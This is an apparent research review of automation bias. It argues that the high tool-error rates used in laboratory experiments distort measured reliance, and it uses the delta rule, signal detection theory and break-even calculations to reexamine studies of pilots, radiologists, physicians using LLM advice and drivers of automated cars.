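Suppose someone thinks a tool is 95% reliable and updates that estimate by the delta rule, with a fixed learning rate of 0.1. One correct output raises the estimate by half a percentage point, to 95.5%. One error lowers it by 9.5 points, to 85.5%, because errors are more surprising. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* attributes the large effect of errors to an expectation that automation will be perfect, but the delta rule produces a large effect even when the person expects some errors.

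The rule also suggests how learning would differ between the laboratory and real work. If a tool makes one error in every eight cases, evenly spaced, the same learner's estimate moves between about 82% just after an error and 92% just before the next. If it makes one in 1,000, the estimate falls to about 90% after the error and is back above 99% within 22 cases. For the other 970 or so cases, the learner is almost certain that the tool is right, which people hardly ever are in experiments with frequent errors.

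Several studies have found that people underestimate reliable tools, as the students in Skitka's experiment did when they estimated how reliably the aid announced events. A simple delta rule does not explain this, because over many cases its estimates average out at the tool's true reliability. People may remember errors better than successes, or they may begin with a low opinion of the tool and learn slowly.

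### Why people miss rare errors

Even when people have no automation to rely on, they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for pictures of hand tools among other objects on a cluttered background. People missed 7% of the hand tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when 1% did.

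Someone who checks a tool's outputs is searching for its errors, so the same effect should apply. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, explains why. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average than correct ones, but some correct outputs look odd and some wrong ones look fine, so the person has to decide how suspicious an output must look before they reject it. If nearly all outputs are correct, a slightly odd one is probably correct too, so it makes sense to demand stronger evidence before rejecting it. The person then misses a larger share of the tool's errors.

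Sensitivity, written *d′*, measures how far apart wrong and correct outputs look. It is the difference between their average suspiciousness, divided by the spread within each kind. If a proportion *p* of outputs are wrong, the observer who makes the fewest mistakes will catch this share of them:

Φ(*d′*/2 − ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/*d′*),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. For *d′* = 2 and *p* = 0.12, the logarithm is about 1.99. Dividing it by 2 gives roughly 1, which cancels the first term, and Φ(0) is 50%. Other error rates give very different results:

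| Share of outputs that are wrong | Share of tool errors caught | Share of correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 12% | 50% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% |

The observer changes only the standard of evidence from row to row, while looking equally hard and distinguishing wrong outputs from correct ones equally well.

The calculation assumes that suspiciousness follows a bell curve with the same spread for wrong and correct outputs, that the observer knows the true error rate, and that cases do not influence one another. It also assumes that checking takes no effort and that letting an error through is as bad as rejecting a correct output. This last assumption matters most. If letting an error through is ten times as bad, the observer should catch 44% of errors in the last row instead of 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the figure returns to 84%.

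Real people change their standard less than this observer would. Wolfe's participants missed 7% of targets when half the pictures had one, which implies a *d′* of about 2.95 if they made false alarms at the same rate. An ideal observer with that sensitivity would miss 23% of targets when 10% of pictures had one, and 53% when 1% did. The participants missed 16% and 30%. So the figures of 84%, 50% and 10% show the direction of the effect but are probably too extreme as a forecast.

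Sensitivity may also fall when errors are rare. A person who doesn't look at an output can't tell whether it is wrong, and the student pilots looked at their gauges much less when the alarm was perfect. People may therefore be more likely to miss an error from a reliable tool, both because they look less and because they need stronger evidence to decide that the tool is wrong.

The prevalence effect also makes manual practice a weaker baseline in the gauge experiment. Faults that needed a response were more common during practice than afterwards, so detection might have fallen somewhat even without automation.

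### The same cancers in the clinic and the laboratory

Very few patients screened for breast cancer have it, but researchers can show radiologists the same images in a laboratory at any prevalence they choose. Screening is therefore the closest available test of whether a laboratory's high rate of events changes what professionals detect, although the targets are tumours and not tool errors.

*Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* (Gur et al., 2003), an early test, found that readers' accuracy did not change significantly with the prevalence of abnormalities. Fourteen readers interpreted chest X-rays in sets where prevalence ranged from 2% to 28%. But the study measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a reader finds a randomly chosen abnormal image more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. This area does not change when readers start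 to demand stronger evidence before calling an image abnormal. The ideal observer in the table above has an area of 0.92 in all three rows, even though the share of errors caught falls from 84% to 10%. The null result is good evidence that rarity did not make readers much less able to tell abnormal images from normal ones, but it leaves open whether they would have missed more abnormalities in practice.

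In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during normal screening and 12% of the same cancers in the later session.

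With 50 cancers, the clinical figure has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and even the bottom of that range is above 12%. But the later session differed in more than prevalence, because the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that their answers would not affect a patient. Either fact could have changed how carefully they read or how readily they reported a cancer.

The radiologists also caught far more cancers in the clinic than we would expect if they considered a missed cancer and an unnecessary recall equally bad. An ideal observer who weighed the two errors equally and caught 88% of cancers at a prevalence of 50% would catch only about 14% if five in every 1,000 mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists caught 70%, presumably because they regard a missed cancer as much worse.

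Kunar and colleagues (2017) studied both rarity and automation in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*. They tested non-radiologists in a laboratory, so they could change the prevalence of cancer while keeping the setting the same. People missed a larger share of cancers when cancers were rare. Computer prompts that marked suspicious areas helped when they marked a cancer, but when they failed to mark one, people were more likely to miss it than they were without prompts. These results support prevalence as a cause of the gap that Evans and her colleagues found, and suggest that rarity and reliance on a tool can both increase misses, at least among novices.

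Errors of this kind are rarer than the cancers themselves. If five in 1,000 mammograms show cancer and the computer fails to mark one cancer in ten, a reader will see an unmarked cancer once in 2,000 mammograms. An experimenter who counted only the mammograms with cancer would put the same computer's error rate at 10%, close to the rates in the founding experiments. The rate across all mammograms is the relevant one for a reader deciding how closely to look at the next image.

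## Which findings are distorted, and in which direction

The critics conclude that laboratory results misstate what happens in real work. Whether that follows depends on the result, because experiments on automation bias report three different quantities:

- The following rate is how often people follow the tool when it is wrong.
- The cost of a tool error is how much worse people do on the cases the tool gets wrong than comparable people do on the same cases without it.
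- The overall effect is how much better or worse people do with the tool across all cases.

Skitka's experiment produced all three. Students with the aid followed most of its wrong directives and missed far more of the events it did not announce than students without an aid, yet they got more events right overall. The aid could therefore seem harmful or helpful to someone who saw only one of these results.

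A high error rate probably makes the rate at which people follow the tool look too low, because people tend to watch a tool more closely when it often misses events. This applies only if they notice how unreliable the tool is. In a short experiment without feedback, they may never notice, and the rate then mostly reflects what they expected of the tool beforehand.

The effect of a tool error on performance is harder to predict, because it also depends on how well people do without the tool. People who use a reliable tool should do worse when it fails, which makes the effect larger. But people without a tool also miss a larger share of events when events are rare, and in most experiments events are common. In a job where something happened once a day, unaided people would miss a larger share than Skitka's unaided students did, so the gap between them and people with the aid could be narrower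 than in her experiment, even if people relied on the aid more.

High error rates distort the overall effect in the opposite direction to the following rate, making the tool look more harmful than it would be if it seldom failed. The overall effect is an average over cases, so if an experimenter makes the tool wrong in a third of cases, those cases make up a third of the average. People who have grown wary of the tool may also reject some correct advice and lose part of its benefit.

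### The break-even error rate

Suppose a tool is wrong in a share *e* of cases. Then

overall accuracy = (1 − *e*) × accuracy when the tool is right + *e* × accuracy when it is wrong.

Write *R* for people's accuracy when the tool is right, *W* for their accuracy when it is wrong, and *M* for the manual baseline. The tool neither helps nor harms overall when

(1 − *e*)*R* + *eW* = *M*.

The left side equals *R* − *e*(*R* − *W*), so the break-even error rate is

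*e* = (*R* − *M*) / (*R* − *W*).

The top of the fraction is what people gain from correct advice, and the bottom is the difference between having correct and wrong advice.

*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) provides numbers for the formula. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches during which they encountered icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a display that described the icing, and nine had a display that told them what to do about it. One measure was early buffet, the shaking that warns of a stall, which occurred in 20.56% of icing encounters without the aid, 7.87% with correct advice and 73.61% with wrong advice.

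If an encounter without an early buffet counts as a success, *R* is 92.13%, *W* is 26.39% and *M* is 79.44%. The break-even error rate is therefore 12.69 / 65.74, or about 19%. Pilots would have fewer early buffets with the aid than without it if less than about 19% of its advice were wrong.

The percentages match 17 of 216 encounters with correct advice and 106 of 144 with wrong advice, which suggests that each pilot with an aid received wrong advice on eight approaches out of 20. At that rate, 40%, the aid did harm overall. The middle column of the table applies the same three percentages to other error rates:

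| Share of advice that is wrong | Early buffets with the aid | Early buffets if wrong advice always led to one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.5% | 8.8% |
| 5% | 11.2% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 14.4% | 17.1% |
| 20% | 21.0% | 26.3% |
| 40% | 34.2% | 44.7% |
| No aid | 20.6% | 20.6% |

At an error rate of 1%, the aid would cut early buffets by more than half. In 1,000 icing encounters, it would prevent about 126 of them and cause about five.

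This calculation assumes that pilots behave the same at every error rate, which they probably don't. If they trusted a reliable aid more, they would follow more of its wrong advice, and *W* would be lower than in the experiment. The right-hand column shows the extreme case, in which every piece of wrong advice leads to an early buffet. Break-even then falls from 19% to about 14%, and an aid that was wrong 1% of the time would still help a great deal. Greater trust might also make pilots act faster on correct advice, which would make the aid more helpful. The assumption therefore affects the exact break-even point but has little effect on the conclusion that a rarely wrong aid would help.

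The break-even point is also uncertain because only nine pilots flew without the aid. Even if their 180 encounters were independent, the 20.56% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, and break-even could lie between about 10% and 28%. The break-even point would also differ between the two displays, because Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information hurt pilots' performance more when the display told them what to do.

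The formula uses a single manual baseline, which is a problem if the cases that a tool gets wrong are also unusually hard or easy for people. In that case it is better to compare people with and without the tool separately on each kind of case:

break-even error rate = gain / (gain + loss),

where the gain is the improvement on cases the tool gets right and the loss is the decline on cases it gets wrong. In Skitka's experiment, the gain was about 13 percentage points per event and the loss about 51, which gives a break-even rate of 20%. Her aid was wrong on 12% of events, so it helped overall, even though the experiment is famous as a demonstration of harm.

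### Mammograms chosen because the computer failed on them

Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks areas of a mammogram that might be cancer. A British trial compared 50 film readers with and without CAD and found no significant effect on how many cancers they caught or how many healthy women they recalled for further tests. But the trial included only about 16 cancers that CAD had missed, too few to show how readers respond to a miss. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) therefore put together a new set of films for *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*.

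Alberdi and colleagues used mammograms from 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer. CAD missed 20 of the 30 cancers, marking only the wrong area on 11 and nothing on nine. In the earlier trial, it had missed between 27% and 35% of the cancers in each set. Twenty readers from that trial read the new films with CAD. They caught so few cancers that the researchers recruited another 19 readers to read the same films without it.

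| | Correct decisions without CAD | Correct decisions with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that CAD marked correctly | 90% | 81% |
| Cancers with marks only in the wrong area | 66% | 53% |
| Cancers with no marks | 46% | 21% |
| Healthy women, some marks | 87% | 92% |
| Healthy women, no marks | 88% | 94% |

Readers caught 52% of the cancers with CAD and 68% without it. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films, but readers still caught fewer of the rest with CAD (61%) than without it (73%).

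A high error rate usually makes people wary, but Alberdi and colleagues tried to prevent this. They didn't tell readers that CAD would do worse than before, and they kept the number of correctly marked cancers close to that in the earlier sets so that the extra misses would be less obvious. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the earlier trial, and five found its marks more useful. The rate at which readers followed CAD is therefore probably less understated here than in most other experiments with so many tool errors.

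If CAD missed only 10% of cancers, and readers behaved as they did in the experiment, they would catch about 77% of cancers with CAD and 87% without it. This reweighting narrows the gap from 16 percentage points to 10, but no error rate would close it, because readers with CAD did worse even on the cancers it marked correctly, which makes the gain in the break-even formula negative.

The remaining gap isn't good evidence that CAD harms detection at realistic error rates. Most of it comes from the correctly marked cancers, where the difference was not statistically significant. Alberdi and colleagues also could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The readers with CAD recalled fewer women of every kind, including healthy ones, so they may have required stronger evidence before recalling anyone.

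Signal detection theory gives a rough check on this. On its bell-curve scale, a standard stricter by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations would explain every row of the table except the cancers with no marks, where the shift was 0.7. Readers without CAD caught 46% of the unmarked cancers. The stricter standard alone would reduce that to about 33%, but readers with CAD caught only 21%. On this estimate, about half of the fall came from readers treating the absence of marks as a sign that there was no cancer, and that half is the study's most convincing evidence of automation bias.

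The share of cancers in the set distorts the results too. Readers made 73% of their decisions correctly with CAD and 81% without it, but half of those decisions concerned women with cancer. If only five women in 1,000 had cancer and CAD missed a tenth of the cancers, readers with CAD would catch about half a cancer fewer per 1,000 women screened and recall about 40 fewer healthy women, so they would be right more often overall. Overall accuracy is of little use here, though, because a missed cancer is much worse than a needless recall.

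Alberdi and colleagues accept that experimental conditions, such as the unrealistic numbers of cancers and CAD errors, could have produced the behaviour they saw. They also point out that both groups read the same films, so the number of cancers is unlikely to explain the difference between the groups.

### Recent trials with planted errors

In several trials since 2025, experimenters have deliberately given doctors wrong advice from an AI system. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those doctors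 scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points.

The 14-point difference is an average over six cases, three of which had planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the difference on each flawed case was about 28 points. With one flawed recommendation in 20, the average difference would then be 1.4 points, and with one in 100 it would be 0.3. The high error rate doesn't undermine the finding that doctors do worse with flawed advice than with sound advice, but the 14-point difference applies to a tool that is wrong half the time.

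All the doctors in this trial had access to AI, so there is no manual baseline, and the 28 points combine the harm of bad advice with the loss of whatever help good advice would have given. The trial also doesn't directly measure how often doctors followed bad advice. According to its registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), doctors earned points for plausible alternative diagnoses, for evidence on both sides and for sensible next steps, so a doctor who accepted a wrong diagnosis could still score fairly well.

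Qazi and colleagues let doctors choose whether to consult ChatGPT, which is closer to practice than making everyone read its advice. About 70% of doctors in both groups consulted it, according to a summary of the trial, NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The averages therefore include doctors who never saw a planted error, and the effect on those who did was presumably larger. The similar rates also suggest that three flawed cases didn't discourage many doctors from consulting it.

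A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a remedy with 72 doctors who received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating from three other language models, shown with a coloured traffic light. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest.

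If that improvement came entirely from the flawed cases, it would shrink to less than one point with only one flawed recommendation in 20. False warnings would also matter more. For every flawed recommendation, there would be 19 sound ones that the traffic light could make a doctor doubt, compared with one in the trial. A high error rate can therefore exaggerate the benefit of a safeguard as well as the harm of a tool.

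Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, did include a manual baseline. They asked 259 American clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which can be caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each clinician saw three patients without AI and then six with it. The AI's predictions for three of those six were misleading about at least one cause. Clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without any AI and 50% of the time when they saw a misleading prediction.

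These percentages cover only the predictions that an automatic filter would have hidden as potentially harmful, about nine in ten of which were wrong. They estimate the effect of a tool error, so rarer errors wouldn't directly lower them, but could change how clinicians behave. The error rate was also lower than "three patients in six" implies. Each patient had three predictions, so if each misleading case had one wrong prediction, only three of the 18 predictions were wrong (17%).

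Following wrong advice may not explain the whole 12-point fall. Instead of the misleading predictions, a second group saw a message that the AI was leaving the decision to them, and they were right 55% of the time. That was not significantly different from 62%, but they more often failed to give a needed treatment than clinicians without AI did. Some may have taken the message to mean that the patient didn't have the condition.

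Jabbour and colleagues say they balanced the mix of patients to have enough statistical power to study misleading predictions. Their stated limitations are that an online survey differs from a hospital, where clinicians may feel more pressure to be right, and that participants may have needed more training with the tool. They don't discuss whether so many errors made clinicians wary.

Some of the largest effects come from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned each mammogram to a standard category of suspicion after seeing an AI's suggestion. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very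 experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

The experiment compares correct suggestions with wrong ones, so the break-even error rate depends on how accurate radiologists would have been alone. If inexperienced radiologists would have been right 75% of the time, the AI would stop helping them once 8% of its suggestions were wrong. If they would have been right 65% of the time, it would help until about 25% were wrong. The experiment's error rate was 30%, so the AI would have lowered their accuracy overall in either case. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated.

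### Rates that count every case

Researchers sometimes report automation bias as a share of all decisions, including those where the tool was right. That share changes with the tool's error rate even if people's behaviour doesn't.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI. Their first answer had been right in 38 of those 67, so the paper reports an automation bias rate of 38 out of 560, or about 7%. If the AI had been wrong a tenth as often, the rate would have been about 0.7%, although the experts would have been just as inclined to follow a wrong suggestion.

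In the other 29 changes, the AI corrected a mistake. It therefore spoiled nine more answers than it corrected, though this difference could be due to chance. The two numbers would be equal if the odds of wrong advice fell to 29/38, or about three-quarters, of what they were. For example, if a third of the advice was wrong, that share would have to fall to about 28%.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares West Point cadets with the general public. The public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. Unless correct and wrong advice were equally common, the difference between those two rates reflects the mix of advice as well as people's attitudes. Rejecting correct advice also reduces the tool's overall benefit, and a more reliable tool gives people more correct advice to reject.

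### What survives a realistic error rate

The finding that wrong advice can leave people worse off than no advice is fairly safe. It concerns only the cases the tool gets wrong, so a lower error rate would not dilute it. Students, pilots and clinicians all did worse with wrong advice than comparable people did without a tool, or than they themselves had done without one. The size of the harm is less certain, because how much people rely on the tool and how well they perform without it both change when errors and events become rare.

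A finding of overall harm depends much more on the error rate. In Sarter and Schroeder's experiment, it would reverse at any error rate below about 14%, even if pilots followed all the wrong advice. But a realistic error rate does not guarantee a benefit, because a tool may fail to help even when it is working as intended. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites a large study of everyday breast screening, with no planted errors, by Fenton and colleagues (2007). Accuracy in that study was lower with CAD than without it, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.871 and 0.919 respectively.

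The break-even rate also differs between people. Roy and colleagues cite another analysis, by Povyakalo and colleagues (2013), in which CAD raised the share of cancers caught by 1.6 percentage points among readers who were worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six best readers. A tool can therefore be reliable enough to help most users and still make the best ones perform worse.

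## Experiments in which the tool fails only once

To avoid frequent errors, some experimenters have set the tool to work correctly until it fails once. Participants have not learned from earlier failures that the tool is unreliable, so if they miss the failure, frequent errors cannot be the reason.

The full design also needs a comparison group. The experimenter assigns people at random to work with the tool or by hand, and shows both groups the same sequence of events. The tool handles every event correctly except one, which the experimenter has picked in advance. Nobody in either group gets help with that event, and the experimenter counts how many people miss it. The effect of the tool is then

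share who miss the event with the tool − share who miss it by hand.

Suppose a baggage scanner highlights every forbidden item for an hour and then fails to highlight a knife. If 12 of 20 screeners with the highlights miss the knife, and 4 of 20 screeners without them do, the effect is 60% − 20%, or 40 percentage points. Without the second group, researchers couldn't tell whether the 60% missed the knife because they relied on the scanner or because the knife was hard to see.

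### Divided attention and time on task

In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman applied the design to a flight simulation like the one in the gauge experiment. One group did the tracking, fuel management and engine monitoring together. Another group only monitored the engine, and a third did a simple vigilance task, watching a display for a rare signal. Participants worked through two 30-minute sessions, and the failure came in either the first ten minutes or the last ten.

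About half of the people doing three tasks caught the failure, and fewer caught it when it came late. Most of the people who only monitored the engine caught it, and they did equally well whether it came early or late.

The 1993 experiment had produced the same contrast with a monitor that failed every few minutes, although people with three jobs caught only a third of the constant monitor's errors. Dividing people's attention therefore makes them miss failures whether the failures are frequent or rare. The difference between a half and a third doesn't support any conclusion, because the two experiments may have differed in how noticeable a failure was and how long people had to respond.

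Tiredness or boredom may explain at least part of the drop in late detection. People doing the simple vigilance task also caught fewer late failures, even though they had no other job to distract them. Growing complacency after 20 minutes of faultless performance could also contribute, but growing trust in the monitor doesn't seem to be enough to cause the drop, which did not appear among people who only monitored the engine.

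Molloy and Parasuraman also found that people with three jobs were worse at catching the automation's single failure than at catching engine malfunctions when they monitored the engine by hand. This comparison is stronger evidence linking the misses to the automation than the detection rate alone. But if the manual condition had several malfunctions per session, it had the same weakness as the practice period in the gauge experiment.

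*A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1989) reports an earlier experiment that had a more closely matched baseline and found a much smaller effect. It used a two-hour simulation that Parasuraman and his colleagues later thought too short and too simple. The tool failed twice rather than once, and the failures were far apart.

Forty students watched a simulated radar screen with 16 aircraft on two flight paths. A block of text beside each aircraft gave its altitude and speed. They looked for two kinds of event. In one, three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude, which was easy to see. In the other, two aircraft on the same path had the same altitude, which students could find only by comparing altitudes across the screen. There were 24 of these pairs in two hours, and each stayed at the same altitude for 90 seconds unless the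 student responded. Half of the students had an aid that announced the pairs, but it missed one about 15 minutes into the session and another near the end. The other half watched the same traffic without an aid.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to detect the first missed pair | 28.2 s | 14.1 s |
| Students who detected it | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Average time to detect the second missed pair | 26.0 s | 23.9 s |
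| Students who detected it | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

Thackray and Touchstone found only one significant difference between students with and without the aid, which was how long they took to detect the first pair the aid missed. Some students with the aid took far longer than the rest of their group. Thackray and Touchstone had expected students with the aid to fall further behind as the session went on.

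Students with the aid detected the second failure faster than the first, as Prinzel reports, but only by about two seconds. The gap between the groups closed mainly because students without the aid had become ten seconds slower. Their average time across all pairs rose from 19.8 seconds in the first hour to 30.4 in the second. Both groups reported being much more bored and tired at the end. Someone who saw only the aided group's detection times would have concluded that two hours at the screen had not slowed anyone down.

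Students in both groups noticed the three Xs about equally quickly and never missed one. Thackray and Touchstone take this as a sign that everyone kept scanning the screen. But the Xs are visible at a glance, so students with the aid could have looked at every aircraft and noticed any Xs while leaving the altitude comparisons to the aid. This would explain why they were slow to find the first pair it missed.

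Several features of the experiment made failures easier to catch than in Molloy and Parasuraman's three-job condition. Students had only the radar screen to watch, and they had 90 seconds to respond. With the ten seconds allowed in the gauge experiment, many students in both groups would have failed to respond in time. The experimenters had also warned the aided group that the aid would miss a few pairs and that catching them was an important part of the job. Thackray and Touchstone suspect that this instruction kept students alert, and the two groups did report similar levels of effort.

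The result is therefore weak evidence that rare failures are harmless. A sizeable difference could easily go undetected with groups of 20, and the aid missed two of 24 pairs (8%), which is not very reliable by the standards of real work. The aid clearly helped, however. Students with the aid took 6.6 seconds on average to locate a pair it had announced, roughly 18 seconds less than the unaided group. They saved nearly seven minutes in total on these 22 pairs and lost about 16 seconds on the two it missed.

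Two hours may also be too short for complacency to develop. Bailey and Scerbo, whose 2007 experiments linked higher reliability to worse monitoring, had people fly a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. The test included a single automation failure over three sessions. People monitored less well as they gained experience with the system and when the displays demanded more thought. The effect of demanding displays fits Thackray and Touchstone's finding that students kept noticing Xs quickly but became slower at comparing altitudes. The effect of experience is harder to interpret, because Bailey and Scerbo compared more reliable systems with less reliable ones, and people who monitor without automation for three sessions may get worse too, as the unaided students did in two hours.

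### Experienced controllers and pilots

Students who have just learned a task might rely on an aid more than people who do it for a living. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, therefore tested qualified air traffic controllers. With an automated aid to help them detect conflicts, the controllers handled simulated traffic under "Free Flight", a proposed system in which pilots and controllers share decisions about the pilots' routes.

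Controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with the aid when it was reliable, but when it was inaccurate, they were better at detecting a particular conflict by hand. The manual comparison makes this stronger evidence than a detection rate alone, because controllers could evidently find the conflict without the aid. The result also shows that professional experience does not prevent a tool's error from impairing detection. Both findings match the pattern in Skitka's experiment with students.

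Another way to keep people from getting used to failures is to make each one different. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, which have computer screens instead of dials. On simulated flights, each pilot encountered several kinds of automation failure, once each. Catching one kind gives a pilot no practice at recognising the next, although it may make the pilot more suspicious of the automation in general. Some of the failures could lead pilots to miss an event, and others could lead them to follow a wrong indication.

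Mosier and colleagues also tried making pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. This is a correlation, and naturally careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

The pilots all flew with automation, so nobody knows how many of the same events they would have missed without it. Skitka acknowledged in her report to NASA that the group's research had worked on the assumption that automation makes people less vigilant. She wrote that the student experiment, which included an unaided group, was meant to test this directly. It produced a clear result, but only by giving each student six events that the automation missed.

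### Cars that need the driver to take over

Driving researchers have used unexpected failures to test how well people supervise a self-driving car. In a 1999 simulator experiment, 20 people drove both a normal car and one on an automated highway, where it could travel in a platoon as little as a quarter of a second behind the car in front. When the automation failed in an emergency, drivers had to take control of the speed to avoid ending up ten centimetres from that car, and only half of them did.

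An experimenter can't easily recreate this event for people driving by hand, because they control their own speed and would hardly ever get so close. The automation clearly created the danger, but it is less clear why half of the drivers did nothing. They may not have been watching, may not have realised that the automation had failed, or may have reacted less urgently because the car was simulated.

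Experiments published in 2018 used a real car on a Swedish test track and filmed the drivers' eyes, which made these explanations easier to separate. The 106 drivers were Volvo employees who did not work on driving automation. Their car automatically steered and kept its distance from a car in front at up to 70 km/h. After half an hour, the car in front swerved and revealed an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a bag of rubbish, about three seconds before the driver's own car would reach it. For 30 drivers, the car braked by itself. The other 76 had to intervene, and 21 of them (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it.

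The experimenters had tried several ways to prevent these crashes. All 76 drivers received warnings if they looked away from the road for too long, and some also had to keep their hands on the wheel. Some had attended a class about a week earlier on what the car could not handle. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but neither the reminders nor the class stopped the crashes. The experimenters concluded that the drivers who crashed had seen the obstacle without understanding that they needed to act.

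A driver who reacted promptly could have avoided it. At 70 km/h, a car covers about 58 metres in three seconds. A driver who takes one second to react travels 19 metres before braking. If the car then slows by 8 metres per second every second, which is hard braking on a dry road, it stops after another 24 metres. The total is 43 metres, which leaves about 15 metres to spare, and the driver could also steer.

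However, no one faced the same situation while driving manually. Some manual drivers might also freeze when the car in front swerves, or decide that it is safe to hit a bag of rubbish. The 28% is therefore an upper limit on the share of these drivers who crashed because they were supervising automation. Some of the drivers had already seen the car drift out of its lane 15 minutes into the drive, so the obstacle was not the first failure they saw.

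### One miss and one false alarm

Most of these experiments tested whether people notice an event that the automation has missed. *Near-Perfect Automation* (Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory and two universities, also tested whether they notice a false alarm. In that experiment, 73 people supervised three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two errors: it missed one target and raised one false alarm.

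Participants overlooked the miss about twice as often as the false alarm (66% against 33%). In the same laboratory's 2019 experiment, where the three displays were between 70% and 95% reliable, people overlooked misses about 2.5 times as often as false alarms. High error rates therefore do not account for the difference between the two kinds of tool error. A likely reason is that a false alarm directs people to something they can check, whereas after a miss they have to find the target without a prompt.

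The third of participants who did not identify the false alarm came closest in this experiment to making commission errors. This result, along with the false fire message that nearly all pilots obeyed, suggests that people accept wrong indications from automation even when they have seen few or none before. There is less evidence on this than on missed events.

Foroughi and colleagues also recorded trust and eye movements. Trust fell among participants who detected the failures but rose among those who didn't. The delta rule predicts this if users count an unnoticed error as a correct output. Suppose a tool is wrong in 3% of cases and its user notices a third of those errors. The user's estimate of its reliability will settle around 99% instead of 97% and stay there unless someone else points out the errors.

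Participants who detected the failures looked at the centre feed for longer and returned to it more often. Those who detected the false alarm also had a more complex pattern of eye movements in the two minutes around it. Noticing the false alarm may partly explain this second result, since those two minutes included the minute after it appeared, when people who had become suspicious would look around more.

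### What follows without a manual baseline

People who had seen the automation make no errors, or hardly any, still missed failures in flight simulations, in simulated and real cars, and on search displays. This rules out the strongest version of the critics' argument, that people miss failures only because experimental tools fail so often. The conclusion does not require a manual baseline.

To show that people missed the failure because they had a tool, an experiment also needs a manual baseline. The experiments by Molloy and Parasuraman, Thackray and Touchstone, and Metzger and Parasuraman all had one. In the first and third, people detected fewer events with the automation than by hand. In Thackray and Touchstone's, people with the automation were slower to detect the first failure but detected almost as many events as people working by hand.

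The pilots in 1998, the drivers in both car experiments and the 73 people who searched the Naval Research Laboratory's feeds had no such comparison. For the search feeds, the missing comparison makes a large difference. Without automation, Wolfe's participants missed 30% of targets when 1% of pictures contained one. If 30% of people searching the feeds by hand would also have missed the target, the automation would account for 36 of the 66 percentage points. If the target was so faint that 60% would have missed it by hand, the automation would account for only six.

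People also differ in how well they do the task without the tool. In simulated air traffic control, those who are better at spotting conflicts unaided respond faster and more accurately when automation fails. A low detection rate among novices may therefore partly reflect a lack of skill at the task. Randomly assigning people to work with or without the tool deals with this by giving both groups a similar mix of skill, but if everyone has the tool, researchers cannot separate the effects of skill and reliance.

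The recent trials in which doctors received advice from an AI system did not use the single-failure design. If only one of the six cases had misleading advice, instead of three, the error rate would still be 17%, which is unrealistic and higher than in Skitka's experiment. In the trial with doctors in Pakistan, six cases took up to 75 minutes. At that pace, a doctor would need about 21 hours to complete 100 cases, one of them with flawed advice. An aid that checks a radar screen or a row of gauges handles far more cases per hour, so the design takes much less time for monitoring than for slow expert judgement.

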